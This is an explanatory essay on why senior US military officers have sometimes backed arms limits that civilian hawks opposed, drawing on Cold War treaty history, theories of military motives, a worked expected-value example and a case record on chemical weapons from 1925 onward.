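# Why military institutions sometimes favor arms control more than civilian hawks do

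## What is being compared: officers, civilian hawks and arms limits

Arms control means agreed or self-imposed limits on weapons, their testing, their deployment or their use. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a series of such limits, chiefly on nuclear arms, and American officials had to bargain over them at home as well as with Moscow. Uniformed leaders, meaning serving senior officers, have sometimes backed or at least tolerated a limit that civilian hawks fought, contrary to the common picture of generals wanting more weapons and civilians wanting fewer. A civilian hawk is a civilian official, legislator or commentator who favors military strength or pressure over negotiated limits. If the officers' motives apply beyond these cases, defense establishments might also support limits on advanced artificial intelligence.

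Scholars disagree about what the Cold War limits were for. The strategist Thomas Schelling and many other early theorists wanted stability, a balance in which neither side could disarm the other by striking first. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the two governments aimed more broadly to contain dangers, such as a nuclear-armed West Germany, that might have drawn them into war. Neither purpose requires disarmament, so a person could want both a strong military and arms control, as some officers did.

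Arms limits come in three kinds. A ban rules out a whole class of weapon or activity. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 barred its members from nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty ruled out nationwide missile defenses. A numerical limit lets each side keep a weapon but caps how many it may have. The 1979 Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) II treaty set a ceiling of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers for each side. A rule of behavior governs what forces do, as in the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement on the conduct of American and Soviet warships near each other. Many such rules are confidence-building measures, which reduce accidents and misreading between rivals without cutting their forces. Another is the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, which lets members fly observation aircraft over one another's military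 sites.

What an armed service loses depends on the kind of arms limit. A ban can end a mission, a cap shrinks one, and a rule of behavior restricts what commanders may do without taking away equipment.

### The chiefs and the defense secretary's civilians

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (the chiefs) are the heads of the US armed services and their chairman, who advise the president and the secretary of defense. Franklin Roosevelt created the group in January 1942 without a formal charter, according to Rearden's official history, *Council of War* (2012). Congress established it in law in 1947 and added a chairman in 1949. The group now has eight members under the *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2024) section of the United States Code: the chairman, the vice chairman, and the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and National Guard. Congress made the vice chairman a member in 1992,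 the head of the National Guard in 2011 and the head of the Space Force in 2019.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise but do not command. Orders go from the president through the secretary of defense to the commanders of forces in the field. Until 1986 the chiefs gave their advice as a body and generally sought a single agreed view. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of that year made the chairman alone the principal military adviser, though he must present any dissent from the other members together with his own advice. A position of "the chiefs" in 1963 was therefore an agreement among rival services, while a chairman's position today may be one officer's judgment.

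The secretary of defense also has a civilian staff, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, whose senior members are mostly political appointees. These civilians and the chiefs often disagree, and which side is more hawkish changes with the administration. In 1963 Secretary Robert McNamara wanted a test ban and the chiefs did not. By the early 1980s the positions had reversed. Jonathan Howe, a retired admiral who directed the State Department's politico-military bureau early in the Reagan administration, recalled that the chiefs and the State Department were often closely aligned, while the defense secretary's civilians, whose leading figure was Richard Perle, took a different position. Howe was speaking in 2000 at a round table of former and serving officials. *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler 2001) is the published transcript. Many of the speakers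 had made careers in arms control, so their recollections warrant some caution.

### Memoranda, meetings and testimony

The chiefs' opinion of a proposed limit appears in internal memoranda, meetings with the president, and testimony to the Senate. These versions often differ because they have different writers and audiences.

A memorandum usually starts with a civilian's question. Morton Halperin, who worked in McNamara's Pentagon, told the round table about a case from about 1968, when the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, suggested a ban on biological weapons. McNamara asked the chiefs, who sent the question to the Army, which owned the program. The Army sent it to the people who ran the program, and they wrote that they could accept no limits at all. The Army's chief of staff saw no reason to fight his own staff, and the chiefs did not attack one another's programs. The advice McNamara received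 from the chiefs as a body was therefore the opinion of the office with the most to lose from a ban.

In 1969 Halperin was on the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defense policy, and the staff put the question differently. They asked for a list of options with arguments for and against each, which were then discussed at a meeting with President Nixon. In Halperin's account, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs met with Nixon almost every week and could not forecast disaster every time. He conceded "some degradation" but added that if the president thought the matter important, "we can live with it." Halperin was recalling events three decades old, and the declassified papers from 1969 show the chiefs resisting harder than he described, but his point about the two settings still holds.

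The chiefs' memoranda could be unexpectedly favorable. Also in 1968, Harold Brown, then secretary of the Air Force, approached the chairman about a proposal to limit strategic missiles, and the chairman appointed a general, Royal Allison, to work on it informally with civilians from the State and Defense departments. When formally asked for their view, the chiefs replied that the agreement, if properly implemented, would advance American security. Halperin recalled widespread astonishment, because until then the most the chiefs would say for such an agreement was that it did no harm. The most likely explanation is that this time one of their own officers had helped write the proposal.

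Because testimony is public, officers trained in a tradition of civilian control are reluctant to contradict the president in front of Congress. Rearden describes the Joint Chiefs of the Kennedy years as deferring to the president by instinct. Present law does, however, allow any member of the Joint Chiefs to make recommendations to Congress after informing the secretary of defense.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty went through all three settings within a few months. Kennedy was unsure that the chiefs would support a ban, and the 13-member delegation that negotiated it in Moscow in July 1963 included no representative of the chiefs. That month they were considering a draft memorandum that advised rejection unless "overriding nonmilitary considerations" dictated otherwise. On July 24 Kennedy called them to the White House and asked for their cooperation. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman and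 a personal friend of the president, remembered their response as "controlled enthusiasm." Taylor kept pressing, the chiefs shelved their objections, and during the Senate's review they gave the treaty what Rearden calls a grudging endorsement. The chiefs would therefore count as opponents if judged only by the draft and as supporters if judged only by their testimony.

### Why presidents want the endorsement

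In US practice, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present and voting, so 34 senators can defeat it if all 100 vote. The president, not the Senate, then ratifies it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the Committee on Foreign Relations receives the text first and may decline to act, in which case the treaty stays with the committee from one Congress to the next. Once a treaty reaches the floor, a simple majority of senators can attach reservations and other conditions.

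A senator with military doubts about a treaty can more easily justify voting for it if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top officers, endorse it, and has a strong reason to vote against it if they object. Rearden judges that the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty would almost certainly have failed if the chiefs had opposed it.

Their support rested on four safeguards, the term for programs or guarantees that the chiefs ask for in return for accepting a treaty. They wanted:

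- an aggressive program of underground tests
- up-to-date research and development facilities
- a standing ability to resume tests in the atmosphere
- better means of detecting Soviet cheating.

Raymond Garthoff, who was then at the State Department, remembered the negotiation with the chiefs over these as one of the key issues apart from the talks with the Russians. The practice lasted. David Aaron, who helped to steer the 1972 agreements through Congress from the National Security Council staff, said at the round table, "You had to give the JCS something." He said that by 1972 the list also included things the White House staff wanted, such as cruise missiles, in which the services had little interest.

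New weapons reassured officers, and Cameron finds that further advances in the nuclear arsenal also convinced some skeptical hawks that the United States could still defend its interests under the treaties. In 1963 McNamara told senators that the test ban could even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground.

Contests of this sort are unusual. By its own account, the United States Senate has given unconditional consent to the vast majority of treaties that presidents have submitted. Treaties that require the Senate's two-thirds consent make up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era, the Congressional Research Service (2023) reports. The rest, including the Incidents at Sea agreement, are executive agreements, which do not need that consent, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law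 and Agreements* (2018) explains. A president can also impose a limit alone, as George H. W. Bush did in September 1991 when he announced the withdrawal of all ground-based short-range nuclear weapons worldwide. Without a vote to win, a president has less need to offer the chiefs something in return for their endorsement, and historians may have no testimony to compare with the private papers.

### Degrees of support

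These positions are too varied to sort into "for" and "against," so the scale below has five steps, from most to least favorable. The examples are invented, and all concern one proposal, an agreement with a rival power that limits each side to 300 armed drones on its warships.

| Step | What uniformed leaders do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | They raise the idea themselves, before civilians ask | The head of the Navy, worried about a costly race, writes to the secretary of defense to suggest talks on a cap |
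| Supported | They endorse a civilian proposal on its merits and ask for nothing in return | Asked for a view, the chiefs reply that the cap would leave the fleet safer |
| Accepted with conditions | They agree in exchange for safeguards | The chiefs will endorse the cap if Congress pays for better surveillance of the rival's ships |
| Accepted under pressure | They advise against the limit, then give way to the president or secretary | The chiefs call the cap a mistake, the president summons them, and they tell the Senate that it is tolerable |
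| Opposed | They advise rejection and hold to it | The chairman tells senators that the cap would put crews at risk |

Some cases fit more than one step. The chiefs won conditions in 1963, but "accepted under pressure" describes them better, because they had been considering a recommendation to reject the treaty and changed their position only after Kennedy and Taylor intervened. Where two labels fit, the less favorable one is safer because it does not credit officers with a willingness they may never have had. The chiefs' 1968 reply on strategic missiles counts as support.

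### The claim as a test

The claim about officers and hawks can be tested by asking whether uniformed leaders were closer to accepting a given limit than the hawkish civilians of the day. This requires a specific proposal, named hawks, and evidence of each side's position at the same time and in comparable settings. Because the test is relative, the claim holds for a limit that the chiefs accepted only under pressure if the hawks still opposed it, and fails for one that both groups supported equally warmly. Civilians who favored arms control are not part of the comparison, so McNamara's enthusiasm for the test ban is not evidence against the claim.

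The 1963 test ban treaty is weak evidence that military officers favor arms control more than civilian hawks do. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, opposed the treaty. Carl Kaysen, Kennedy's deputy national security adviser, recalled that McCone sent someone to help a Senate subcommittee gather testimony against it. In private that July, the Joint Chiefs of Staff held views close to McCone's. By the time the Senate reviewed the treaty, the chiefs had become somewhat more favorable and McCone had not, but this difference emerged in public only after Kennedy had pressed the chiefs.

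Choosing only the cases that fit makes the claim look stronger than it is. A list of treaties is already selective, because limits that the chiefs firmly refuse tend to be dropped early and never become treaties. After the chiefs' refusal on biological weapons in 1968, neither McNamara nor Rusk was willing to ask President Johnson to overrule them, and the proposal, Halperin said, went into a desk drawer. If Nixon's staff had not revived it, it would not appear on any list of arms control measures. A fair count has to include refusals and abandoned drafts, as well as the limits that officers and hawks opposed together.

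Officers sometimes testify for arms limits out of loyalty to the administration, and this is easily mistaken for conviction. Admiral George Anderson's term as head of the Navy ended in August 1963, the month in which the three governments signed the test ban, and Kennedy did not extend it. Anderson had clashed with McNamara during the Cuban missile crisis, and nothing suggests that the treaty was the reason, but his colleagues knew that the president controlled their appointments. Memoranda can instead overstate opposition to limits when the people who run the affected program write them. Halperin advised separating the issues on which the chiefs would "fall on their sword" from those on which they only wanted the president to know their opinion. That is hard to do from one document, and a change of position between settings is usually more informative than any single statement.

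Retired officers keep their rank and its authority, but unlike serving officers they speak for themselves and no longer have a program to protect or a president to satisfy. Not all of them lean toward restraint. Edward Rowny, a retired lieutenant general who had represented the Joint Chiefs in the SALT II talks, became President Reagan's chief negotiator on strategic arms, and colleagues remembered him as one of the toughest people in the administration. In the same years, the serving chiefs advised Reagan to stay within the existing strategic arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed similar restraint.

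## Theories of why a military would want or resist a limit

The chiefs' advice to Reagan on strategic arms is equally consistent with several motives. They may have valued knowing roughly how many Soviet missiles to expect, worried that an arms race would take money from ships and tanks, or thought that the agreements required them to give up little. Such an explanation is useful only if different behavior by the chiefs would have counted as evidence against it.

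Theorists have explained officers' motives in two ways. Samuel Huntington, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), and Morris Janowitz, in *The Professional Soldier* (1960), studied officers as professionals whose work teaches them certain habits of judgment. Morton Halperin, Barry Posen, Jack Snyder, Stephen Van Evera and Jeffrey Legro studied armed services as organizations that want money, missions and freedom from interference. Most of these theorists wrote about war and war plans and said little about treaties, so applying their theories to arms limits requires some inference.

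Resistance is easier to explain than support. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, points out that the Pentagon's job is to provide security by supplying weapons and military options, while arms control is meant to provide it by removing some of them. Few Pentagon offices gain anything from a treaty.

### Motives for accepting a limit

Officers are most willing to accept limits on things they do not want. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), Halperin described what he called organizational essence, the dominant group's view of what a service's missions and equipment should be. A service fights for whatever belongs to its essence and is indifferent to the rest, or even glad to lose it if it takes money from the core. Many successful agreements fit this idea. Miller notes that they kept weapons out of places that had none, such as Antarctica and the seabed, or covered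 weapons that "nobody had much incentive to use," such as biological ones.

Low usefulness does not explain cases where officers give up a weapon that their own war plans relied on, or fight for one that those plans ignored. The evidence must predate the limit, because people who have lost a weapon tend to call it useless afterwards. Judgments of usefulness also depend on who is asked, as the Army's 1968 reply on biological weapons showed.

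A limit can also help one service at another's expense. Huntington writes in *Interservice Competition and the Political Roles of the Armed Services* that before the Second World War a service's disputes were usually with civilians, and the Navy fought naval disarmament almost alone. After 1945 the services competed with each other for money and missions. An Army general may then favor a cap on bombers, provided that the savings stay in the defense budget. Programs within a single service can also compete. Legro (1994) found in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that the British Royal Air Force saw a possible use for poison gas but was willing to go without it once gas threatened to take funds from bombing with explosives.

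If budgets drive the chiefs' positions, the service that owns a weapon should resist a limit on it while its rivals stay neutral or approve. If a service gave up a well-funded program of its own and got nothing in return, that would be evidence against this theory. The services have different habits, so the split is more likely to show in their separate papers than in joint memoranda. RAND's research on competition among the services after 1986 treats each service's culture as an influence on how it competes.

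Retaliation in kind, an enemy's use of the same weapon in reply, often falls first on troops, ports and airfields. A civilian may judge a weapon by the harm it threatens to the enemy, while a commander also has to consider what his own units would suffer in return. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, judges that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. Such fear is a reason to limit a weapon's use more than its possession. An officer may want both sides to promise not to use a weapon first and still insist on a stockpile to deter the enemy.

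Interest in such a promise should fade when the enemy can no longer retaliate. Legro's 1994 article describes a case in which restraint outlasted part of the danger. In 1942, when India was vulnerable to gas attack, the British Army chose to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China. The British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, after the threat to India had passed. Legro attributes this to a dislike of gas warfare in the British services. But Germany was still fighting in 1944, so fear for troops and cities in Europe could also explain it.

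Commanders also fear losing control of their own forces. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation* trace the military emphasis on obedience to "grave fears of keeping any control at all once the battle starts." The notes also describe modern forces as fragile because many depend on a few very valuable ships or aircraft. Japan, for example, lost four aircraft carriers in a single day at Midway.

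An accident can push a country into a kind of war its leaders did not choose. On September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine captain torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia*, despite orders to follow the international rules that protected such ships. The sinking killed 112 people, and Legro counts it among the causes of the unrestricted submarine warfare that followed.

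Officers who fear accidents and loss of control should favor rules of behavior, especially where the two sides operate close together, as warships do. If they rejected a rule that would have prevented collisions without making them give up a mission, fear of accidents would not be their motive. They should also dislike any rule that shifts decisions from commanders to distant officials, since they want to keep that control.

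Planners gain from a limit when it narrows the range of threats they must prepare for. Suppose a rival may have 200 to 600 missiles in ten years, and a prudent planner buys one shelter for each missile the rival might have. Without a limit, the planner buys 600 shelters. A verified cap of 300 cuts that to 300, even if the rival would have stopped at 250 anyway. Skeptics of arms control know this argument well. David Trachtenberg, a former deputy under secretary of defense, opened a panel published in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings* (2025) by calling the record of arms control "checkered," and he listed predictability about strategic programs among the benefits that believers still expect.

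An officer who wants predictability should care more about how long a treaty lasts and whether compliance can be checked than about the exact limit it sets. An officer who readily accepts a cap that either side could drop next month must want it for some other reason.

Professional honor is harder to isolate as a motive. Huntington saw officers as specialists in managing violence on behalf of the state, and the law of war separates that work from plain killing. A weapon that kills soldiers and civilians alike makes that distinction harder to draw. Janowitz put more weight on politics, and a speaker in The Trebuchet's *Panel Remarks* prefers him to Huntington because he wanted officers to understand the political effects of their forces and operations at home and abroad.

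The history of gas in the First World War counts against the idea that honor restrains armies. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* (Mattox 2020) describes how both sides moved from hating gas to enduring it and then to embracing it. Moral disgust is also a poor guide to how much suffering a weapon causes. Legro notes that in the Second World War the Allies came to accept burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some people considered gas illegitimate for the same task. Honor would be the best explanation if officers refused a weapon that was effective, plentiful and usable without fear of retaliation. Such cases are hard to find, partly because a despised weapon gets little money or training and so becomes less effective.

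The chiefs can also trade their support for concessions, as they did with the four safeguards of 1963. In 1972, Miller writes, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the chiefs made a broad program of new strategic weapons a fairly explicit condition of their support for SALT I, the first agreements on strategic arms. The bargaining starts long before a treaty reaches the Senate, and Miller uses this to explain why the chiefs have generally endorsed finished treaties. By then they have won concessions, and officials have dropped what the chiefs would not accept. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger did not pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads partly because they thought Laird and the chiefs would demand too much in return for their support.

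A president has some choice over how much to concede to the chiefs for their support. Friend and Weiner (2022), discussing Weiner's book *Managing the Military*, argue that civilians defer to the chiefs by choice, even on subjects where they have knowledge and analysis of their own. *Arms Control's Strange Bedfellows*, an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, gives a more cynical version of the bargain, in which arms control keeps the Pentagon happy because endless talks are a reason to keep weapons as bargaining chips. If the chiefs support a treaty only in exchange for safeguards, their support should collapse when Congress refuses to fund those safeguards. Chiefs who kept defending the treaty after that would need another reason to support it.

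### Motives for resisting a limit

A service fights hardest to keep the weapon around which it has built its schools, careers and war plans. Legro uses the term "organizational culture" for a service's beliefs about the right way to fight, and his clearest example is the RAF. Hugh Trenchard, who headed the RAF, put the effect of bombing on morale at twenty times its material effect, and he was known to keep only officers who agreed with him. Winston Churchill had long doubted that bombing civilians could win a war, but by July 1940, as prime minister, he saw no other way to defeat Hitler. Legro argues that the plans and aircraft the RAF had prepared left him few alternatives. Officers also have a personal stake, since they have only one possible employer and usually cannot move to another country's forces, whereas doctors and lawyers can find other clients, according to the MIT notes.

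Legro tested the cultural explanation on seven episodes from the Second World War between Britain and Germany, involving submarine attacks, gas and the bombing of cities. Both governments had begun the war wanting restraint in all three. His theory predicted that unintended incidents would occur and spread only where the weapon suited a service's preferred way of fighting. German submariners had trained to attack trade, and one of them sank the *Athenia*. The Royal Navy saw little value in such attacks, and a British submarine let the German liner *Bremen* go when it could have torpedoed it.

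Legro's cultural theory matched the outcome in all seven episodes. Traditional organization theory, which holds that every military seeks freedom of action and tends to escalate, matched three. This comparison somewhat overstates the support for Legro's theory, because he devised it and judged the cases himself, and all seven come from one war between two countries.

Applied to arms limits, the theory implies that officers will trade away a powerful weapon that does not suit their way of war but resist giving up a central weapon, even one that is nearly obsolete. A service that gave up its central weapon without resistance or a replacement would refute the theory.

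Officers also plan for the worst. Van Evera (2001) argues in *Militarism* that militaries spread eight mistaken beliefs. For instance, they exaggerate the hostility of other states and the advantage of moving first, and they understate the costs of war. He explains this by their need to persuade civilians to buy force, which they do by stressing how much civilians may need it. A more innocent explanation is that underestimating an enemy can lose a battle, while overestimating it only wastes money. On either account, an officer who assumes the worst about a rival will expect it to cheat on a treaty.

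Officers who exaggerate threats to win support for their own service's weapons have no reason to exaggerate a threat that calls for another service's weapons, but officers who exaggerate out of caution still have reason to. Both explanations would be wrong if officers were no more pessimistic than civilian analysts about a rival's compliance.

Inspection creates a conflict for a worst-case planner, who wants to see everything on the rival's side and show nothing on his own. Miller recalls that the early arms control theorists imagined inspectors who could enter factories and military installations, examine budget records and question key personnel. Jerome Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser, wrote that some Western experts feared Soviet deceit so much that no imaginable level of inspection would reassure them.

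Secrecy also limits how much a military's own government can interfere with it. According to the MIT notes, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, worked hard to hide its nuclear war plan from politicians and Pentagon officials. Satellites later let each side count the other's missiles without sending inspectors onto its bases. If officers had opposed treaties because they disliked inspection itself, their resistance should have eased at that point. Unchanged resistance would suggest that inspection had been an excuse.

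Several theorists argue that militaries prefer to attack. An attacking force can carry out the plan it has rehearsed, while a defender has to respond to someone else's. Attack also justifies larger forces and budgets. Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, weighs this organizational explanation against one based on the balance of power, using France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. Jack Snyder, in *The Ideology of the Offensive*, finds that the French, German and Russian armies all planned to attack before 1914 although considerable evidence favored defense. He argues that militaries have this bias even when their motive is self-defense. Van Evera (1984) called the mood of those years a cult of the offensive.

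Air forces have their own reasons to want or resist a limit. Carter explains in a paper published by the US Air Force's Air University that aircraft can't defend anything while parked and use up fuel while flying, whereas an attacker can mass its aircraft at a time and place of its choosing. Air Force doctrine has repeatedly described airpower as inherently offensive. Carter thinks the attacker's advantage depends on technology, and that a defender able to react quickly over a wide area would cancel it.

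If military services favor offense, they should resist limits on bombers, long-range missiles and forward bases, and readily give up defenses. The French army between the world wars does not fit this view well, because it planned for defense. Neither do the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff of 1971, who resisted a ban on missile defenses.

### Huntington's cautious officer and the offense-minded staff

Huntington saw the military officer as a pessimist who, as Kaplan recounts in *Looking the World in the Eye*, had to anticipate "irrationality, weakness, and evil in human nature." Such an officer wants strong forces because he expects war, but he is slow to recommend war because he expects it to go badly. Although he shares that reluctance with arms controllers, he is not naturally one of them, because he doubts that a rival will keep an agreement and wants the weapons anyway. In Huntington's wider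 theory, as Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* describes it, the external threat and the country's laws and ideology shape relations between soldiers and civilians, and the dominant American ideology is a liberalism hostile to the military.

Van Evera argues that militaries are "both unwarlike and war-causing." They want civilians to buy military forces, and civilians persuaded by the arguments for buying them may decide to use them. The same person can therefore be both Huntington's officer and Snyder's planner, advising against a war while keeping a plan for a sudden attack in case one comes later.

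The two accounts conflict once a crisis begins. Huntington's officer would welcome delay, since he rarely feels ready. An officer who believes the side that moves first will win cannot risk waiting, and he will object to limits on alerts, forward deployment and weapons suited to surprise attack. Schelling and other stability theorists wanted these limits. Huntington's officer might accept them if they bound both sides and could be verified.

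Huntington and Van Evera also disagree about whether officers have in fact been more hawkish than civilians. Huntington claimed that they had been more dovish. Van Evera's rough count found militaries somewhat more hawkish overall, but he attributes the difference to countries such as Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941, where officers had come to believe their own propaganda. Once he sets those countries aside, the difference disappears. That step is questionable. If militaries are prone to believe their own arguments, these cases are evidence of how militaries behave, even if the officers became hawkish only while serving. Van Evera concedes that neither he nor Huntington made a complete survey, though Richard Betts's study of Cold War crises covers part of the record. A sympathetic critic of Huntington's book, writing for the Ashbrook Center (2007), concludes that the theory does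 not fit the evidence of the Cold War.

Janowitz allowed for more variety among officers, distinguishing absolutists, who think force should aim at complete victory, from pragmatists, who want force matched to a political purpose. *Decoding Morris Janowitz* uses the distinction to argue that the United States should devote more resources to peacetime engagement, stability operations and unconventional warfare. A pragmatist may value a treaty that an absolutist considers a handicap, so the advice a president gets would depend partly on which officers he had appointed. Janowitz's account is weaker if chiefs with very different outlooks take the same position whenever their service's budget is at stake.

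Officers may also disagree about why wars start. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who reasoned that arms control meant to prevent war needs a theory of what causes war. An officer who thinks weakness invites attack will find most limits dangerous, while one who thinks wars result from accidents, or from each side's fear that the other will strike first, has reason to want some limits.

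### A worked example

An officer and a civilian hawk can agree on every military fact and still disagree about a ban. Take an invented weapon that costs 10 units. It is worth 12 if the rival lacks it and only 3 if the rival matches it. Building it therefore gains 2 if the rival does nothing and loses 7 if the rival follows. If p is the probability that the rival will match the weapon, the expected net value of building it is:

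(1 − p) × 2 + p × (−7) = 2 − 9p

Under a verified ban, neither side has the weapon or pays for it, so the ban is worth 0. The ban is the better choice when 2 − 9p is below 0, which means p is greater than 2/9, or about 22 percent.

Now suppose a civilian makes the same estimates but adds 5 for looking strong to voters or to the rival. The weapon is then worth 7 − 9p to the civilian, who prefers the ban only when p exceeds 7/9, or about 78 percent. At even odds, the officer expects building to lose 2.5 and the civilian expects it to gain 2.5. The officer prefers the ban and the civilian opposes it whenever p is between 2/9 and 7/9.

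An officer whose service has built its identity around the weapon might also add 5 to the value of building it, and would then reach the same answer as the hawk. In general, a bonus of b moves the threshold to (2 + b)/9, so anyone whose bonus exceeds 7 opposes the ban even when certain that the rival will follow. Safeguards can offset the bonus. At even odds, an officer with a bonus of 5 prefers building to the ban by 2.5, so a package of other programs worth 3 would win that officer's consent.

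Fear of retaliation lowers the threshold. If the rival's matching weapon would kill enough of one's own troops to cut the value of having the weapon from 3 to −2, the expected net value of building it becomes 2 − 14p, and the ban is better when p is above 1/7, or about 14 percent.

The risk of cheating makes a ban less attractive. Suppose the rival secretly breaks the ban with probability q, and facing the weapon without having it has a value of −12. The ban's expected value is then −12q. At even odds, an officer with no bonus prefers the ban only if q is below about 21 percent. Worst-case planning can therefore lead an officer to favor or oppose the ban, depending on whether the officer worries more about a race or a violation.

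A civilian who thinks the rival is too poor to match the weapon a ban would cover, and puts the chance of a match at 10 percent, prefers to build it even without caring about looking strong. To distinguish this hawk from one who values looking strong, a historian needs their estimates of the rival as well as their votes.

### What each motive predicts

The most useful cases for testing these motives are those where they conflict. If a service prizes a weapon that also endangers its own troops, a mutual ban sets service identity against fear of retaliation, and the service's choice is evidence of which mattered more. A ban with generous safeguards on a weapon that nobody values and most officers find disgusting would win support under three of the motives at once, so it would provide little evidence of which one mattered.

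| Motive | Limits that officers should back | Limits that officers should resist |
|---|---|---|
| Low military usefulness | Bans on weapons that their war plans ignore | Bans on weapons that their war plans rely on |
| Competition for budget and missions | Caps on another service's programs | Caps on their own programs, or cuts whose savings leave the defense budget |
| Fear of retaliation in kind | Mutual promises not to use a weapon first | Destruction of stockpiles that deter the enemy |
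| Fear of accidents and loss of command | Rules of behavior, and direct contact between commanders | Rules that give distant officials control over local decisions |
| Predictable enemy forces | Lasting caps that they can check | Caps that either side can drop at short notice |
| Professional honor and the law of war | Bans on weapons that kill soldiers and civilians alike | None on this ground alone |
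| Endorsement traded for safeguards | Any limit that comes with programs they want | Limits that bring them nothing in return |
| A weapon central to a service's identity | Limits on weapons outside its way of war | Any limit on the central weapon |
| Worst-case planning | Limits that leave them safe even if the rival cheats | Limits under which a hidden violation could be decisive |
| Dislike of inspection | Limits that satellites can check | Limits that bring foreign inspectors onto their bases |
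| Preference for the offensive | Limits on defenses | Limits on bombers, long-range missiles, alerts and forward bases |

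## Case record: chemical and biological weapons, 1925 to 1997

American diplomats first signed an agreement not to use poison gas in 1922, but the Senate did not agree to give up the weapons themselves until 1997. In between, uniformed leaders took almost every position from opposition to support, and they were more willing to give up germ weapons than gas.

### Pershing and the Chemical Warfare Service

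Gas injured about 70,000 American soldiers in the First World War, and some senior officers came home disliking it. General Peyton March, the Army's chief of staff, wanted to abolish the Chemical Warfare Service, which the Army had set up in 1918 to handle gas. The Service's officers appealed to Congress, which made the branch permanent in 1920.

General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, succeeded March in 1921. He sat on the committee that advised the American delegates to that winter's Washington conference on naval arms, and it recommended that nations abolish chemical warfare. Pershing feared that chemists might find a gas deadly enough to poison whole populations, and thought permitting any gas would open the way to that one. The Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, also recommended a ban. The conference wrote a ban into a treaty, which the Senate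 approved unanimously, but the treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it. On the scale, Pershing and the Navy's officers supported the limit.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use in war of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods," but members may still make and store both. The Senate had accepted much the same rule three years earlier, so President Coolidge's administration expected little trouble and did little to win votes for the protocol.

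Amos Fries, the general who headed the Chemical Warfare Service, worked against the protocol together with veterans' groups, the American Chemical Society and chemical manufacturers. Their best argument was that gas was more humane than other weapons. According to the Army's own figures, about 2 percent of the American soldiers injured by gas had died, compared with roughly a quarter of those wounded by other weapons. Senator James Wadsworth, who chaired the Committee on Military Affairs and had long pressed for a stronger army, led the opposition on the Senate floor.

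Pershing still favored the ban and wrote to William Borah, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, to support it. But he had retired as chief of staff in 1924 and no longer spoke for the Army. Borah lacked the votes to approve the Geneva Protocol and gave up in December 1926. President Truman withdrew it from the Senate in 1947, and the United States did not join it until 1975.

These events fit the theory that budgets and missions drive officers' positions. The branch that a ban threatened fought it, although the protocol would have left its stockpile alone. The Navy, which had no such branch, had recommended a ban. The events fit the claim about officers and hawks less well. Pershing was much closer than Wadsworth to accepting the limit, but he had retired by 1926, and the serving officers who most influenced the outcome sided with Wadsworth. The military's position that year is therefore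 best labeled "opposed."

### Why armies left gas unused in the Second World War

Germany murdered huge numbers of prisoners with gas, and Japan used it against Chinese troops. But neither side used gas in battle in Europe, and Japan and the United States did not use it against each other. The United States was not even a party to the protocol. Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014), a collection of government documents with commentary, notes that President Roosevelt opposed using gas except as a deterrent, while his administration oversaw the largest expansion of chemical weapons in American history.

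Deterrence is the simplest explanation. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made this argument to President Nixon in 1969, saying that no country had ever started using gas against an enemy that also had it. He cited Italy's attacks in Africa and Egypt's in Yemen, where the victims could not retaliate with gas. Wheeler was arguing for a stockpile, and his rule is hard to apply to 1915, when Germany began large-scale gas warfare against enemies that had very little gas but had the industry to make it.

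Legro argues that gas did not suit any service's preferred way of fighting, so officers neither prepared for it properly nor asked for it. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price starts by asking why people single out gas among many painful ways to kill. He traces the prohibition to a series of historical accidents. Governments banned gas shells at The Hague in 1899, before anyone had used them in a major war, so the rule existed before the weapon had many defenders. In the 1920s the chemical lobby exaggerated what gas could do to cities in order to win money and protection from imports, which helped make gas an object of horror. By 1939, on Price's account, statesmen took for granted that using gas required a special decision that using high explosive did not.

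The explanations predict different behavior when an enemy can no longer retaliate, or when a country is desperate. In June 1940, with a German invasion expected, General Sir John Dill, the head of the British Army, suggested spraying gas on the landing beaches even if the Germans had not used it first. An officer on his staff objected that Britain would give up a moral advantage. Churchill liked the idea, and Britain prepared to carry it out. Dill's suggestion is evidence against both the culture theory and the existence of a strong taboo among officers.

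In July 1944, British officers supported a limit on gas warfare that Churchill wanted to break, and they gave practical reasons. As German flying bombs fell on London, he asked the chiefs of staff to study drenching German cities with gas. He thought moral objections absurd, since both sides had used gas in the previous war without complaint from the churches. The military planners doubted that gas would be decisive and warned that Germany would retaliate, and the chiefs advised against it. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time."

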